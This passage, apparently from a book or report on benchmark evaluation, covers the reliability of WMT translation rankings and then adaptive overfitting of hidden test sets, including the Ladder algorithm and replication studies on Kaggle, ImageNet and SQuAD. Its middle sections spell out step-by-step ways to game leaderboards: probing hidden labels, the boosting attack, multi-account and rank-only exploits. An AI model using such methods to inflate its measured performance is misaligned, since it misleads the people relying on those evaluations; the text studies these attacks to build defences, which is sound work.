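Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall would be expected of a system tuned to score well on automatic metrics. A team can do this without any bad intent. Suppose its system produces eight equally good translations of a sentence, and the team submits the one that a metric scores highest. If the metric makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the eight errors will average about 1.4 standard deviations above zero. The system's score therefore rises by about 2.8 points, though its translations are no better. Evaluators would see the whole gain if they used the same metric, and none of it if they used one with unrelated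 errors.

Training can have a larger effect, because a model rewarded for high metric scores gradually learns to produce whatever the metric overrates. These techniques were common at WMT25. Nine teams selected output with a metric that estimates quality, and eleven used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others according to a metric. Some had trained their systems with GEMBA-ESA, the language-model method that AUTORANK relied on partly because it was supposed to be less open to this bias. In August 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the automatic results might favour systems that re-rank their own output, and that the human ranking would replace them.

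Combining five metrics helps only if their errors differ. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues point out in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that most translation metrics have been developed on WMT's own data, so they may well miss the same errors. It is less certain that this explains all of Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall. Its developers used preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse translations, and teams often use a metric to decide which is better. To find out, someone would have to train the same system without an automatic judge and compare the two.

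Researchers can use the published WMT25 judgements to test automatic metrics. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took about 200 English texts for each of two target languages, with eight competing translations of each text. They checked how closely automatic judges' rankings of the translations matched the human rankings. Their main measure, Kendall's τ, is 100 when the two rankings are identical. A judge that guesses would score about 0 and would pick the translation people liked best 12.5% of the time.

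| Automatic judge | τ, Chinese | Best of eight, Chinese | τ, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-Kiwi-23-XXL, the trained metric with the highest τ | 5.2 | 14.1% | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing two translations at a time | 22.4 | 20.2% | 30.6 |

The trained metrics were close to useless for this purpose, and the language model was much better but still far from matching the human ranking. Some of the remaining gap must come from the human scores, since the Chinese raters at WMT25 often disagreed with one another. Metrics also compare whole systems much better than single texts, because random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of segments. Tuning a system on a metric, however, produces errors that consistently favour that system, and these do not cancel out.

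For their 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate every document eight times, then used Gemini to choose the final version. If WMT ranked this entry with a similar Gemini judge, the ranking would repeat that selection step, including any bias Gemini has toward its own style.

### How far the raters agree

Human raters avoid this bias but have other problems. WMT25 drew its raters from several organisations, and the table shows how much the groups differed. Agreement is the average correlation between raters on segments that all of them scored, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

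| From English into | Raters | Number | Seconds per segment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Paid experts from Toloka AI | 3 | 40 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | Paid experts from Toloka AI | 4 | 97 | 0.85 |
| Icelandic | Translators from a research institute | 5 | 62 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | Paid experts from Toloka AI | 2 | 23 | 0.64 |
| Italian | Employees of Cohere | 7 | 101 | 0.51 |
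| Japanese | Microsoft's professional raters | 40 | 89 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | Microsoft's professional raters | 39 | 96 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | Paid experts from Toloka AI | 4 | 57 | 0.17 |
| Czech | Raters from Charles University | 1 | 79 | Not measurable |

Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement. High agreement does not prove accuracy, because raters can share a bad habit. The Ukrainian raters spent about 0.3 seconds per word of source text. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, reading the source and the translation once would take longer. Each system's score is an average of nearly 400 ratings, which reduces the effect of low agreement on the ranking. But if one rater is strict and another lenient, the ranking can still depend on how the organisers divide the systems between them, and nobody can measure this problem with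 a single rater.

In earlier years WMT included quality checks to catch careless raters, but it dropped them in 2025 because they were expensive and unreliable. Instead, it collected two ratings for every segment and had every rater complete the same "control task", which the organisers can use to estimate how strict or erratic each person is. These measures can show afterwards that a rater was unreliable, but they do not keep unreliable raters out.

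Another study shows how much raters vary even on a single text. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) asked ten annotators with degrees in English to score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. For a typical translation, the scores had a standard deviation of 15.6 points. The average annotator agreed with an expert-revised consensus on only 54.7% of translation pairs. The raters were not WMT's, and the translations may have been close in quality, but the spread is large compared with the few points that often separate leading systems.

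Two repeat studies of WMT data suggest that rankings depend on the raters and the protocol. In the official English–Japanese results of 2025, the human reference alone ranked first. Zouhar and colleagues then had professional translators rescore part of the same material, with nine machine systems and one human translation. The human translation came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three together. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both times. The repeat used only 97 segments and left out fiction, so it does not overturn the official result, but it shows that a second panel may not confirm a clear first place.

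*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar exercise with eight systems from 2024. On one set of texts, WMT's ratings separated the systems into only two groups, one of seven systems and one of a single system. New raters, also using ESA, separated them into six groups. More groups are useful only if the systems are ranked correctly, and the study found that the rankings were inconsistent across protocols.

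Money limits how far WMT can improve on this. In 2025, the 14 language pairs with ESA scores required about 106,000 ratings, or roughly 2,100 hours of work at the average times per rating. Producing translations is now much cheaper than finding out which are best. The organisers paid about $32 to have GPT-4.1 translate the main test set into all the languages.

WMT's judging is also less independent than NIST's was in the speech evaluations. In 2025, Cohere's employees rated the Italian translations while Cohere's Command A was competing. Command A and GPT-4.1 were also among AUTORANK's judges, although both were competitors. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists Tom Kocmi of Cohere as first author of both the official findings and Cohere's own entry, and several other organisers also entered systems. Publishing all the translations and ratings is the main safeguard,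 because a competitor who suspects favouritism can check them.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 rules addressed the weaknesses of AUTORANK. WMT announced that people would judge every primary submission except obviously broken systems, and that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking. A system could no longer collect several provisional first places, or miss human evaluation because of low metric scores.

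To pay for this, WMT planned to spread the ratings unevenly. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea. Raters first score a few segments from every system, then see output more often from systems that currently rank higher. In one version, the chance of choosing a system is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With ten systems, the current leader would receive about 34% of new ratings and the last system about 3%. The researchers prove that this is the best way to divide the work if mistakes near the top matter most and ratings are equally noisy for all systems, though they acknowledge that the second condition fails in practice. Users learn more about which system is best, but developers of weak systems learn less about how weak their systems are.

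WMT also adopted contrastive ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same document side by side. They still mark errors and give each translation its own score, now in steps of five points with a written description of each range. Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on the English–Japanese material described above. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. A fourth translation brought no further improvement. Translations consistently received slightly lower scores when a stronger one appeared beside them. Shuffling the systems spreads this effect across them.

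WMT also changed its references. It encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and provided no human reference for many language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that, in an automatic evaluation, corrected machine translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of all entries, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. Only human ratings can show whether the corrected translations are better or the automatic judge scores text higher because it began as machine output.

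The results came out around the conference in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counted 102,060 scored items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems in the published human ratings. Raters called 49.1% of the errors major. Only 19.2% of segment–system pairs had more than one rating, whereas in 2025 every segment had two. WMT therefore covered more systems but collected less evidence of how much its raters agreed. In July, WMT (2026) reported that it could not obtain human ratings for English–Korean and might not obtain them for English–Japanese.

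The conference also compared automatic judges with the new human scores. Tencent's Hunyuan team reproduces part of the official results for eight language pairs. Judges were scored on how well they matched people's ranking of whole systems, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 and chrF, which only counts overlapping characters, scored 0.890. Two trained metrics of the type used in AUTORANK scored lower, with 0.822 for xCOMET-XXL and 0.724 for an older version of CometKiwi. This is surprising because those metrics are trained on human ratings. One possible reason is that teams now tune their systems on the trained metrics and hardly anyone tunes on chrF. On single segments, Gemini had a clearer lead over chrF, 0.736 against 0.601.

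These figures make a cheap automatic ranking look attractive again, and developers already use the 2026 texts to produce one. In November, Tencent's team published its own scores for dozens of models on 20 of the 23 language pairs. Its scoring tool averages the scores given by two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from the Qwen family. The DeepSeek model that served as a judge came first with 92.6 points and a Qwen model came second with 91.3, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 89.5. Favouritism probably doesn't fully explain this order, because a separate judge built by OpenAI also ranked the DeepSeek and Qwen models above GPT-6.1 Sol. But Tencent chose the judges, the language pairs and the competitors, and ran its own models on texts that were already public.

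## Why repeated submissions wear out a hidden test set

WMT replaces its test material every year, but SQuAD and GLUE kept the same hidden answers for years and scored many submissions against them. Each score depends on the hidden answers, so it reveals something about them. Suppose a referee holds the labels for the 1,000 test messages in the spam-filter example and reports exact scores. A team submits a list of answers, changes its answer for one message, and submits again. The score rises by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if it is wrong. By repeating this for each message, the team can learn every label in at most 1,001 submissions.

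Real competitions have had the same weakness. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes how researchers used scores alone to get a perfect result and rank fourth among 848 entrants in the first stage of a medical imaging contest. The contest was on Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions.

Few teams would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps every change that raises its test score and drops every change that lowers it is doing a slower version of the same thing. Some of the changes it keeps helped only by chance, on those particular test examples. The score inflation that builds up this way is called adaptive overfitting.

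### The guarantee for submissions fixed in advance

Theorists usually work with loss, the share of answers a system gets wrong. Its loss on a test set of n examples is an estimate of its true loss, the share it would get wrong over an endless supply of examples from the same source.

For one system chosen without reference to the test set, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate can stray. The probability of an error greater than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k such systems, the union bound applies: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Together they give

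Pr(any of the k estimates is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

If the organisers accept a 5% risk, they can set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n)

With 4,000 test labels, the permitted error is 0.021 for one submission, 0.035 for 500, and only 0.047 for a million. A hidden test set would therefore last almost indefinitely if teams had to choose all their submissions before seeing any scores.

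The guarantee fails as soon as a submission depends on earlier scores. Hoeffding's inequality applies only when the test examples are a random sample independent of the system being tested. If a team chooses a system based on earlier results on the same examples, the hidden labels have influenced the choice, so the sample is no longer independent of the system.

### The boosting attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this failure without any knowledge of the task. Its example, modelled on Kaggle's rules, has 12,000 test questions with yes-or-no answers. The public leaderboard shows scores on 4,000 of them during the competition, and a private leaderboard uses the other 8,000 to decide the final ranking. The attacker does not need to know which questions belong to which leaderboard.

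1. Write 500 lists of random answers and submit them all.
2. Keep the lists with a public loss of 0.5 or less.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept lists.
4. Submit the result.

A random list has an expected loss of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√4,000, or 0.0079. About 250 of the 500 lists have a loss below 0.5, and these are kept. Their average loss is 0.4937, which is 0.8 standard deviations below 0.5. So a kept list has, on average, a 50.63% chance of being right on any given public question.

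The vote then adds up these small advantages. On average, 126.6 of the 250 votes on a public question are right, 1.6 more than half. The standard deviation of that count is √250/2, or 7.9, so the average is 0.2 standard deviations above half. A normal distribution with that average has 57.9% of its mass above half, so the majority is right on about 58% of the public questions and the public loss is about 0.42.

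The submission is still guesswork, with a loss of about 0.50 on the 8,000 private questions and a true loss of exactly 0.50. The public leaderboard is wrong by 0.08, more than twice the 0.035 error allowed for 500 fixed submissions. The guarantee held for the first 500 lists because the attacker had written them in advance, but a single submission based on earlier scores was enough to break it.

For k random lists and n public labels, the same calculation gives a public loss of roughly

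0.5 − 0.225 × √(k/n)

The error thus grows with the square root of the number of submissions. If the submissions are fixed in advance, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. An attacker can do better by reversing the answers in the bad lists instead of discarding them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) used this version on 1,000 labels and raised the displayed accuracy from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

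The attack still works when the questions are kept secret, because nobody on the team has to see them. The attacker can submit programs instead of lists of answers. Each program computes an arbitrary but fixed yes or no from the text of each question. The final program runs the successful ones and takes a vote of their answers.

An analyst can also overfit a held-out set by following ordinary practice. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They trained on half the examples and held out the rest. Their analyst picked the attributes most correlated with the label in the training half, kept those whose correlations were confirmed in the held-out half, and combined them in a simple classifier. With 500 attributes selected, its accuracy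 was over 63% on both halves. The held-out half seemed to confirm the result only because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

The attack gives a lower limit on how large the error can get in the worst case. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives an upper limit from a tree of possible histories. An exact loss on n yes-or-no questions can take n + 1 values. Each value may lead the team to a different next submission, so after k rounds there are at most (n + 1)^k submissions it could have made. The tree depends on the team's strategy and not on the hidden labels, so the union bound is valid again if it covers every submission in the tree. The resulting limit on the error is of the order of √(k × log(n + 1)/n). For 4,000 labels and 500 submissions this comes to 0.72, which is too large to be a useful guarantee because a random guess has a loss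 of 0.5.

### The reusable holdout

The ceiling is so high because an exact score can lead to many different next steps. Dwork and colleagues proposed releasing less information, using a method that borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing a single data point barely changes the probability of any output. They proved that an analyst who has access to a data set only through such an algorithm is unlikely to find a pattern that holds in those data but not in general.

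Their practical version, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the analyst can inspect freely and a holdout set that only the algorithm can read. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm compares the values on the two sets, adding some random noise to the comparison. If the difference is below a threshold, it returns the training value, and the analyst learns only that the classifier has not overfitted. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout value with noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

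The analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in n, the size of the holdout set, as long as fewer than about n² of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random labels, a threshold of 0.04 prevented the false 63%. The threshold also makes answers less precise, since one could be off by up to 0.04 without any warning.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² arbitrary questions when each may depend on the previous answers. But a leaderboard does not need to answer arbitrary questions, because its readers mainly want to know how good the best system is. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that Thresholdout could be used to run a leaderboard, but that the Ladder, a variant designed for leaderboards, is more accurate.

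### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm shows a team a new score only when the team has clearly beaten its own previous best. The organisers run a separate copy of the algorithm for each team.

1. Choose a step size η, and set the displayed loss R₀ to infinity.
2. Receive submission number t and compute its loss on the hidden labels.
3. If that loss is lower than R₍t−1₎ − η, set Rₜ to the loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
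4. Otherwise, leave the display unchanged, so that Rₜ = R₍t−1₎.
5. Display Rₜ and return to step 2.

Here is an invented example with a step size of 0.02.

| Submission | Actual loss | Loss needed for an update | Displayed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.314 | Any | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.305 | Below 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.297 | Below 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.283 | Below 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.276 | Below 0.28 | 0.28 |

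After the second submission, the team cannot tell whether its change helped slightly, did nothing or made things much worse.

The Ladder does not estimate the loss of every submission, so Blum and Hardt needed a different measure of accuracy. They defined leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed loss and the true loss of the team's best submission so far. With R(fᵢ) for the true loss of submission i,

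leaderboard error = max over t ≤ k of | min over i ≤ t of R(fᵢ) − Rₜ |

The proof again counts possible histories, but there are far fewer of them. Every update lowers the displayed loss by at least η, and the loss cannot go below zero, so there are at most about 1/η updates however many submissions the team makes. A list of which submissions caused an update, with the new values, describes the whole history. Blum and Hardt show that the number of histories is at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2), where k is the number of submissions. For 500 submissions and a step η of 0.1, that is less than 10⁵². With exact scores on 4,000 labels, the count is about 10¹⁸⁰¹.

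Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to this smaller tree gives

Pr(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4k/η) + 1)

A small step keeps the rounding error down but allows more possible histories. The best compromise is a step of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which gives a leaderboard error of the same order. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can reduce the error below order √(log k/n), even when the submissions are fixed in advance. If one of k systems is slightly better than the rest, chance differences on a small test set will prevent any scoring method from identifying it.

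The guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 500 submissions, the best choice of η gives an error of up to 0.22 at a 5% risk, far more than the 0.08 that the boosting attack achieves against exact scores. However, the bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, reaching only about 0.26 at 500,000.

### Trying out the Ladder

Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each test example, takes the standard deviation s of the differences in loss, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n. Similar systems make mostly the same mistakes, so s is smaller and a smaller improvement is enough. If exactly one of two systems is wrong on 10% of 4,000 examples, the required improvement is about 0.5 percentage points. With 1%, it is about 0.16 points.

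In their simulation of the boosting attack with 4,000 public labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce among random lists. The Ladder stayed more accurate because new records become rare. Among 500 random lists in random order, only about seven are expected to beat all earlier ones, so the attacker has about seven useful lists to combine, compared with 250 on the ordinary leaderboard.

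Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, which had 200 teams, 3,600 public test examples and 8,400 private ones. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle. On the private leaderboard, the only change in the top ten was a swap between sixth and eighth place. On the public one, the entry in fifth place dropped to seventh and the two below it each moved up one. These changes were small enough to be due to chance, since only the eighth and ninth submissions differed significantly from the leader after correction for multiple tests.

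The replay shows that the Ladder would have done little damage to the ranking of honest teams. It does not show that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because there had been little overfitting in this contest. It also cannot show how the teams would have worked with less feedback, because they could see Kaggle's full scores while they built all their submissions.

### Attacks on the Ladder, and repairs

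Zheng found a weakness in the version that sets its own step size. An attacker starts with a list of half ones and half zeros, then swaps a one with a zero in each new submission. Correcting a single answer would lower the loss by 1/n, which equals the required margin but doesn't exceed it. A swap that corrects two answers lowers the loss by 2/n, when the margin is only about 1.4/n. The displayed score therefore changes with every successful swap, and the attacker gains two correct labels each time.

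Zheng recommended a fixed step instead, and showed that the organisers need only display each team's best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η. He also showed that if one participant has M accounts, the error bound becomes proportional to (M × log k/n)^(1/3), so extra accounts raise it much faster than extra submissions do. For 4,000 labels and 500 submissions, his bound is about 0.16 with one account and 0.33 with ten. A participant who opens a new account for every submission gets an exact or nearly exact score each time, so the Ladder offers no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt had suggested running one Ladder for each rank instead of for each team, which does not rely on participants having only one account.

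An attacker can work out the hidden answers even if the server shows only ranks. Zheng described an attacker who submits the same answers from two accounts, except for one change in the second. If the second account overtakes the first, the change was right. The attacker then tries another change from the first account, and the two accounts keep overtaking each other until every answer is correct.

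In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) described an attack that makes new records more likely. The attacker, who already knows the answers to some easy questions, first answers them wrongly and guesses at random on the rest. Whenever the displayed score stops changing, he corrects a few of the easy answers, which lowers his loss and gives his next random guesses a new chance of setting a record. Hardt also proved that no algorithm of the Ladder's type can achieve an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), as long as the scores it releases are close to the actual ones.

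Hardt's repair adds random noise both when the algorithm compares a submission with the best score so far and when it displays a new score. The error of this "Shaky Ladder" is of the order of n^(−0.4), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error would take 5.7 times as many test examples, compared with eight times for the original Ladder and four times at the n^(−1/2) rate Hardt conjectured was possible. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the attack. With 4,000 examples, that is 4.7 percentage points, which is large compared with the 0.3 points separating the top five systems on SQuAD.

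Small test sets are common in medical research, where each example may be a patient. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 patients with 1,000 measurements each, none of them related to the outcome, and used about a third of the patients for the public leaderboard. Their simulated attacker submitted one model per measurement and noted which one caused the Ladder's last update. The attacker then tried that measurement in combination with each of the others, and continued in this way, adding one measurement per round. After ten rounds, which took almost 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard displayed a squared error of about 0.4, compared with about 1 for a model that always predicted the average. On new patients, the attacker's model would have done no better than the model that predicted the average.

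Their alternative, LadderBoot, computes the displayed score from random resamples of the test examples, which makes an update hard to tell from noise. Averaging over ten resamples hid the updates well, but with 100 or 1,000 the score was too steady to hide them. An attacker can still submit the same model many times and average the results, so organisers also have to cap submissions or reject duplicates. As a rough illustration, Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that a contest that now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot.

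Blum and Hardt wrote in 2015 that they would like to see the Ladder used in a real competition. A year later, Chaibub Neto and colleagues planned to use these algorithms in DREAM, a series of biomedical challenges. Organisers of well-known leaderboards have relied on simpler measures.

### Caps, rounding, delays and one-shot tests

| Defence | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Submission cap | The number of scores a team can learn from | Extra accounts, and lessons from other teams' scores |
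| Rounding | The detail in each score | Attacks that combine many scores |
| Public and private leaderboards | The effect of feedback on the final ranking | Inflated public scores during the competition |
| Delayed scores | The number of times a team can react in a given period | Large batches of submissions |
| One-shot test | All feedback before the ranking | The need for new test data every time |

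The boosting formula can be used to roughly estimate how tight a submission cap has to be. On a yes-or-no test with 4,000 labels, GLUE's limit of 730 submissions a year would let an attacker gain about 9.5 percentage points. SuperGLUE's limit of 72 would reduce the gain to about 3 points, roughly the error that 72 submissions fixed in advance could show by chance. A cap at that level still allows some leakage, but keeps it from being much larger than the test's existing uncertainty. These estimates cover one account for one year, and a leaderboard may stay open for many years.

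Rounding scores stops a team from testing single answers in the simplest way, but it does little against the boosting attack. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works when scores for a test set of n labels are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Rounding to the fifth decimal place, as Kaggle did, would matter only on a test set of more than ten billion examples. Chaibub Neto and colleagues add that caps and rounding make it harder for honest teams to improve their models.

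A private leaderboard works because the teams make all their submissions before anyone sees a private score, which restores the conditions of the original guarantee. For 501 submissions and 8,000 private labels, the error should stay within 0.025. The organisers can do this only once, because if they publish the private scores and let the teams continue, the private part of the test set becomes another public part. Permanent leaderboards have no closing date, so they have no natural moment for a final test.

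Delaying scores by a few days slows down a team that makes one change at a time, but it hardly affects the boosting attack, in which the attacker sends 500 submissions at once and reacts to the scores only at the end. Withholding scores until after the deadline prevents anyone from using a score to prepare the next submission, which turns the leaderboard into a one-shot test.

### MS MARCO's permanent leaderboards

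*Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers of MS MARCO, a set of search-engine tests from Microsoft, have managed this problem over several years. In the passage-ranking test, a system has to find the best answers to real Bing questions among 8.8 million short texts. The 6,837 test questions are public, but the judgements about which texts answer them are not. The paper compares the leaderboard with TREC, NIST's annual search evaluation, where all teams submit at the same time, typically with three runs each, without knowing how the others have done. On a leaderboard, every team can see earlier results before it submits again.

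They nevertheless chose a permanent leaderboard, because a model could be obsolete within six months and few researchers wanted to wait a year for the next TREC. With a permanent leaderboard, teams can overfit collectively even if each of them is careful. Publishing code is normally good scientific practice, but here it makes the test set wear out faster, because others can rerun the leading team's system with small changes. If ten groups rerun it with different random starting values, the luckiest run may take first place without any improvement in the method.

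The organisers introduced most of their rules after problems had appeared:

- A team may submit no more than two runs in any 30 days, and should not submit runs that differ only in small settings.
- Teams encrypt their runs so that only the organisers can read them. TREC publishes old runs, but on a permanent leaderboard a team could combine the best existing entries and stay on top without a new idea.
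- Teams have to identify themselves. Some had tested systems from throwaway accounts and revealed their names only if the score was good. A team can still stay anonymous on the public page for up to nine months while a paper is under review.

The cap is hard to enforce because the organisers have no firm definition of a team. They treat separate groups within one company or university as separate participants, do not require full member lists, and decide doubtful cases individually. This loose definition matters because of Zheng's result about multiple accounts. By mid-April 2022, the two leaderboards, for passages and whole documents, had received 277 submissions, some from before the rules existed.

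Lin and colleagues had also discussed replacing the hidden test set every quarter, which would keep feedback quick but limit how long anyone could adapt to the same questions. They saw no objection in principle, but by 2022 they had not done it because they lacked the necessary organisation and resources.

### Why the worst case is not the usual case

The theory covers even a team that uses every score as cleverly as possible. Most teams use scores much more crudely, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives two reasons why this makes the test set wear out more slowly.

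The boosting attack needs hundreds of lists with unrelated errors, but real teams usually adjust a few standard designs, which tend to fail on the same hard examples. A better system seldom gets an example wrong that a worse one gets right. The tree of possible submissions therefore contains many near-duplicates, so the union bound has fewer distinct cases to cover.

Researchers also tend to pay attention to a score only if it beats the previous best, since journals and conferences favour new records. Blum and Hardt point out that these researchers are in effect running the Ladder themselves, even if the server returns exact scores, because they ignore the small changes in score that an attacker would exploit. Researchers don't always follow either habit, and a developer who privately tests many variants of a model can depart from both. Still, the habits are consistent with *A Meta-Analysis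 of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, in which Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found little substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

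## How much overfitting to leaderboards has been found

The boosting attack is a constructed worst case. To measure overfitting in ordinary competition, researchers need a second test set on which the teams received no feedback. Kaggle's private leaderboards provide one for every contest. For older benchmarks, researchers have had to build a new test set using the original procedure and run the old systems on it.

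### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Thirty-four of the contests were scored by plain accuracy. If teams had overfitted to the public examples, public accuracy would have kept rising after private accuracy levelled off.

In 33 of the 34 contests, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one. The most popular contest drew 35,247 submissions and still had no visible gap between the two. Averaged over all submissions, they differed by less than 2 points in all but five contests. Public accuracy was higher about as often as private accuracy was, as expected by chance.

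The best submissions showed small signs of overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about 1 point higher on the public examples than on the private ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because its standard error is only 0.24 points with about 60,000 public and 139,000 private examples.

The five contests with larger gaps all had flawed test sets. In one, the public and private examples were not comparable. In three others, the public or private part had only 90, 100 or 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. An accuracy near 50% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a large gap can arise without overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

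Kaggle is a favourable setting, though, because contestants know that the private score decides who wins and so have a reason to distrust the public one. A permanent leaderboard has only a public score. The study also covers only classification and deliberately leaves out changes in rank, many of which happen by chance when hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

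In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. Anyone could score a system on the old test sets as often as they liked, because the CIFAR-10 answers were public and most ImageNet papers used a public validation set. Recht and colleagues took new images from the original sources and had people check them under the original instructions, which produced 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

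Every system lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet system fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. To see what such a fall means, let S be a system's score on the old test and S′ its score on the new one. Let T and T′ be the scores it would get on an endless supply of examples from the old and the new source. Then

S − S′ = (S − T) + (T − T′) + (T′ − S′)

The first term includes any adaptive overfitting. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two sources, and the third is chance in the new sample, which is about 1 point at most for 10,000 images. Nobody can separate the first two terms for a single system, but comparing a series of systems can help. Later systems had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so overfitting should make their gains smaller on the new one. Here is an invented example.

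| System | Old test | New test, harder but no overfitting | New test, equally hard, with overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| Middle | 85 | 74 | 81 |
| Late | 95 | 89 | 84 |

The third column comes from a simple model that Recht and colleagues describe. Each image has a difficulty, each system has a skill, and the new images are harder by a fixed amount. All three scores fall, but the order stays the same and the gaps between systems widen. In the last column, the scores fall less on average, but most of the apparent progress disappears.

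The real results resembled the third column. On CIFAR-10, multiplying the old accuracy by 1.69 and then subtracting 72.7 gave roughly the new accuracy, so a system that had led another by 5 points now led it by about 8.5. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11. The order of the systems hardly changed on either test.

Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test's difficulty can change. Online workers helped build ImageNet by picking the photographs in a grid that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it, and the original test images averaged 0.71. The researchers built three new test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images.

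| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule thus moved the same systems' average accuracy by 14 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the matched set's extra difficulty to the matching itself. A frequency based on a few workers is noisy, so some images get a high value by luck and are harder than that value suggests. After they measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Even if adaptive overfitting caused all of that remainder, it would account for less than a third of the drop.

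The replication can't rule out overfitting that raised every system's score by the same amount. Researchers could test for that only with a second random sample that the benchmark's creators had drawn at the start and kept hidden, and Recht and colleagues knew of no such sample.

Rankings can stay the same even when the data changes much more. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. Researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between methods, but less so for a user who needs to know how often a system will be wrong.

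### New questions for SQuAD

SQuAD keeps its test set hidden, so it is closer to the strict form of a common task. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues reran more than 100 of the systems submitted to SQuAD, with their original settings, on 7,938 new questions. They drew 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD had used, took the text as it stood around June 2016, and had online workers write questions under nearly the same instructions as the original workers.

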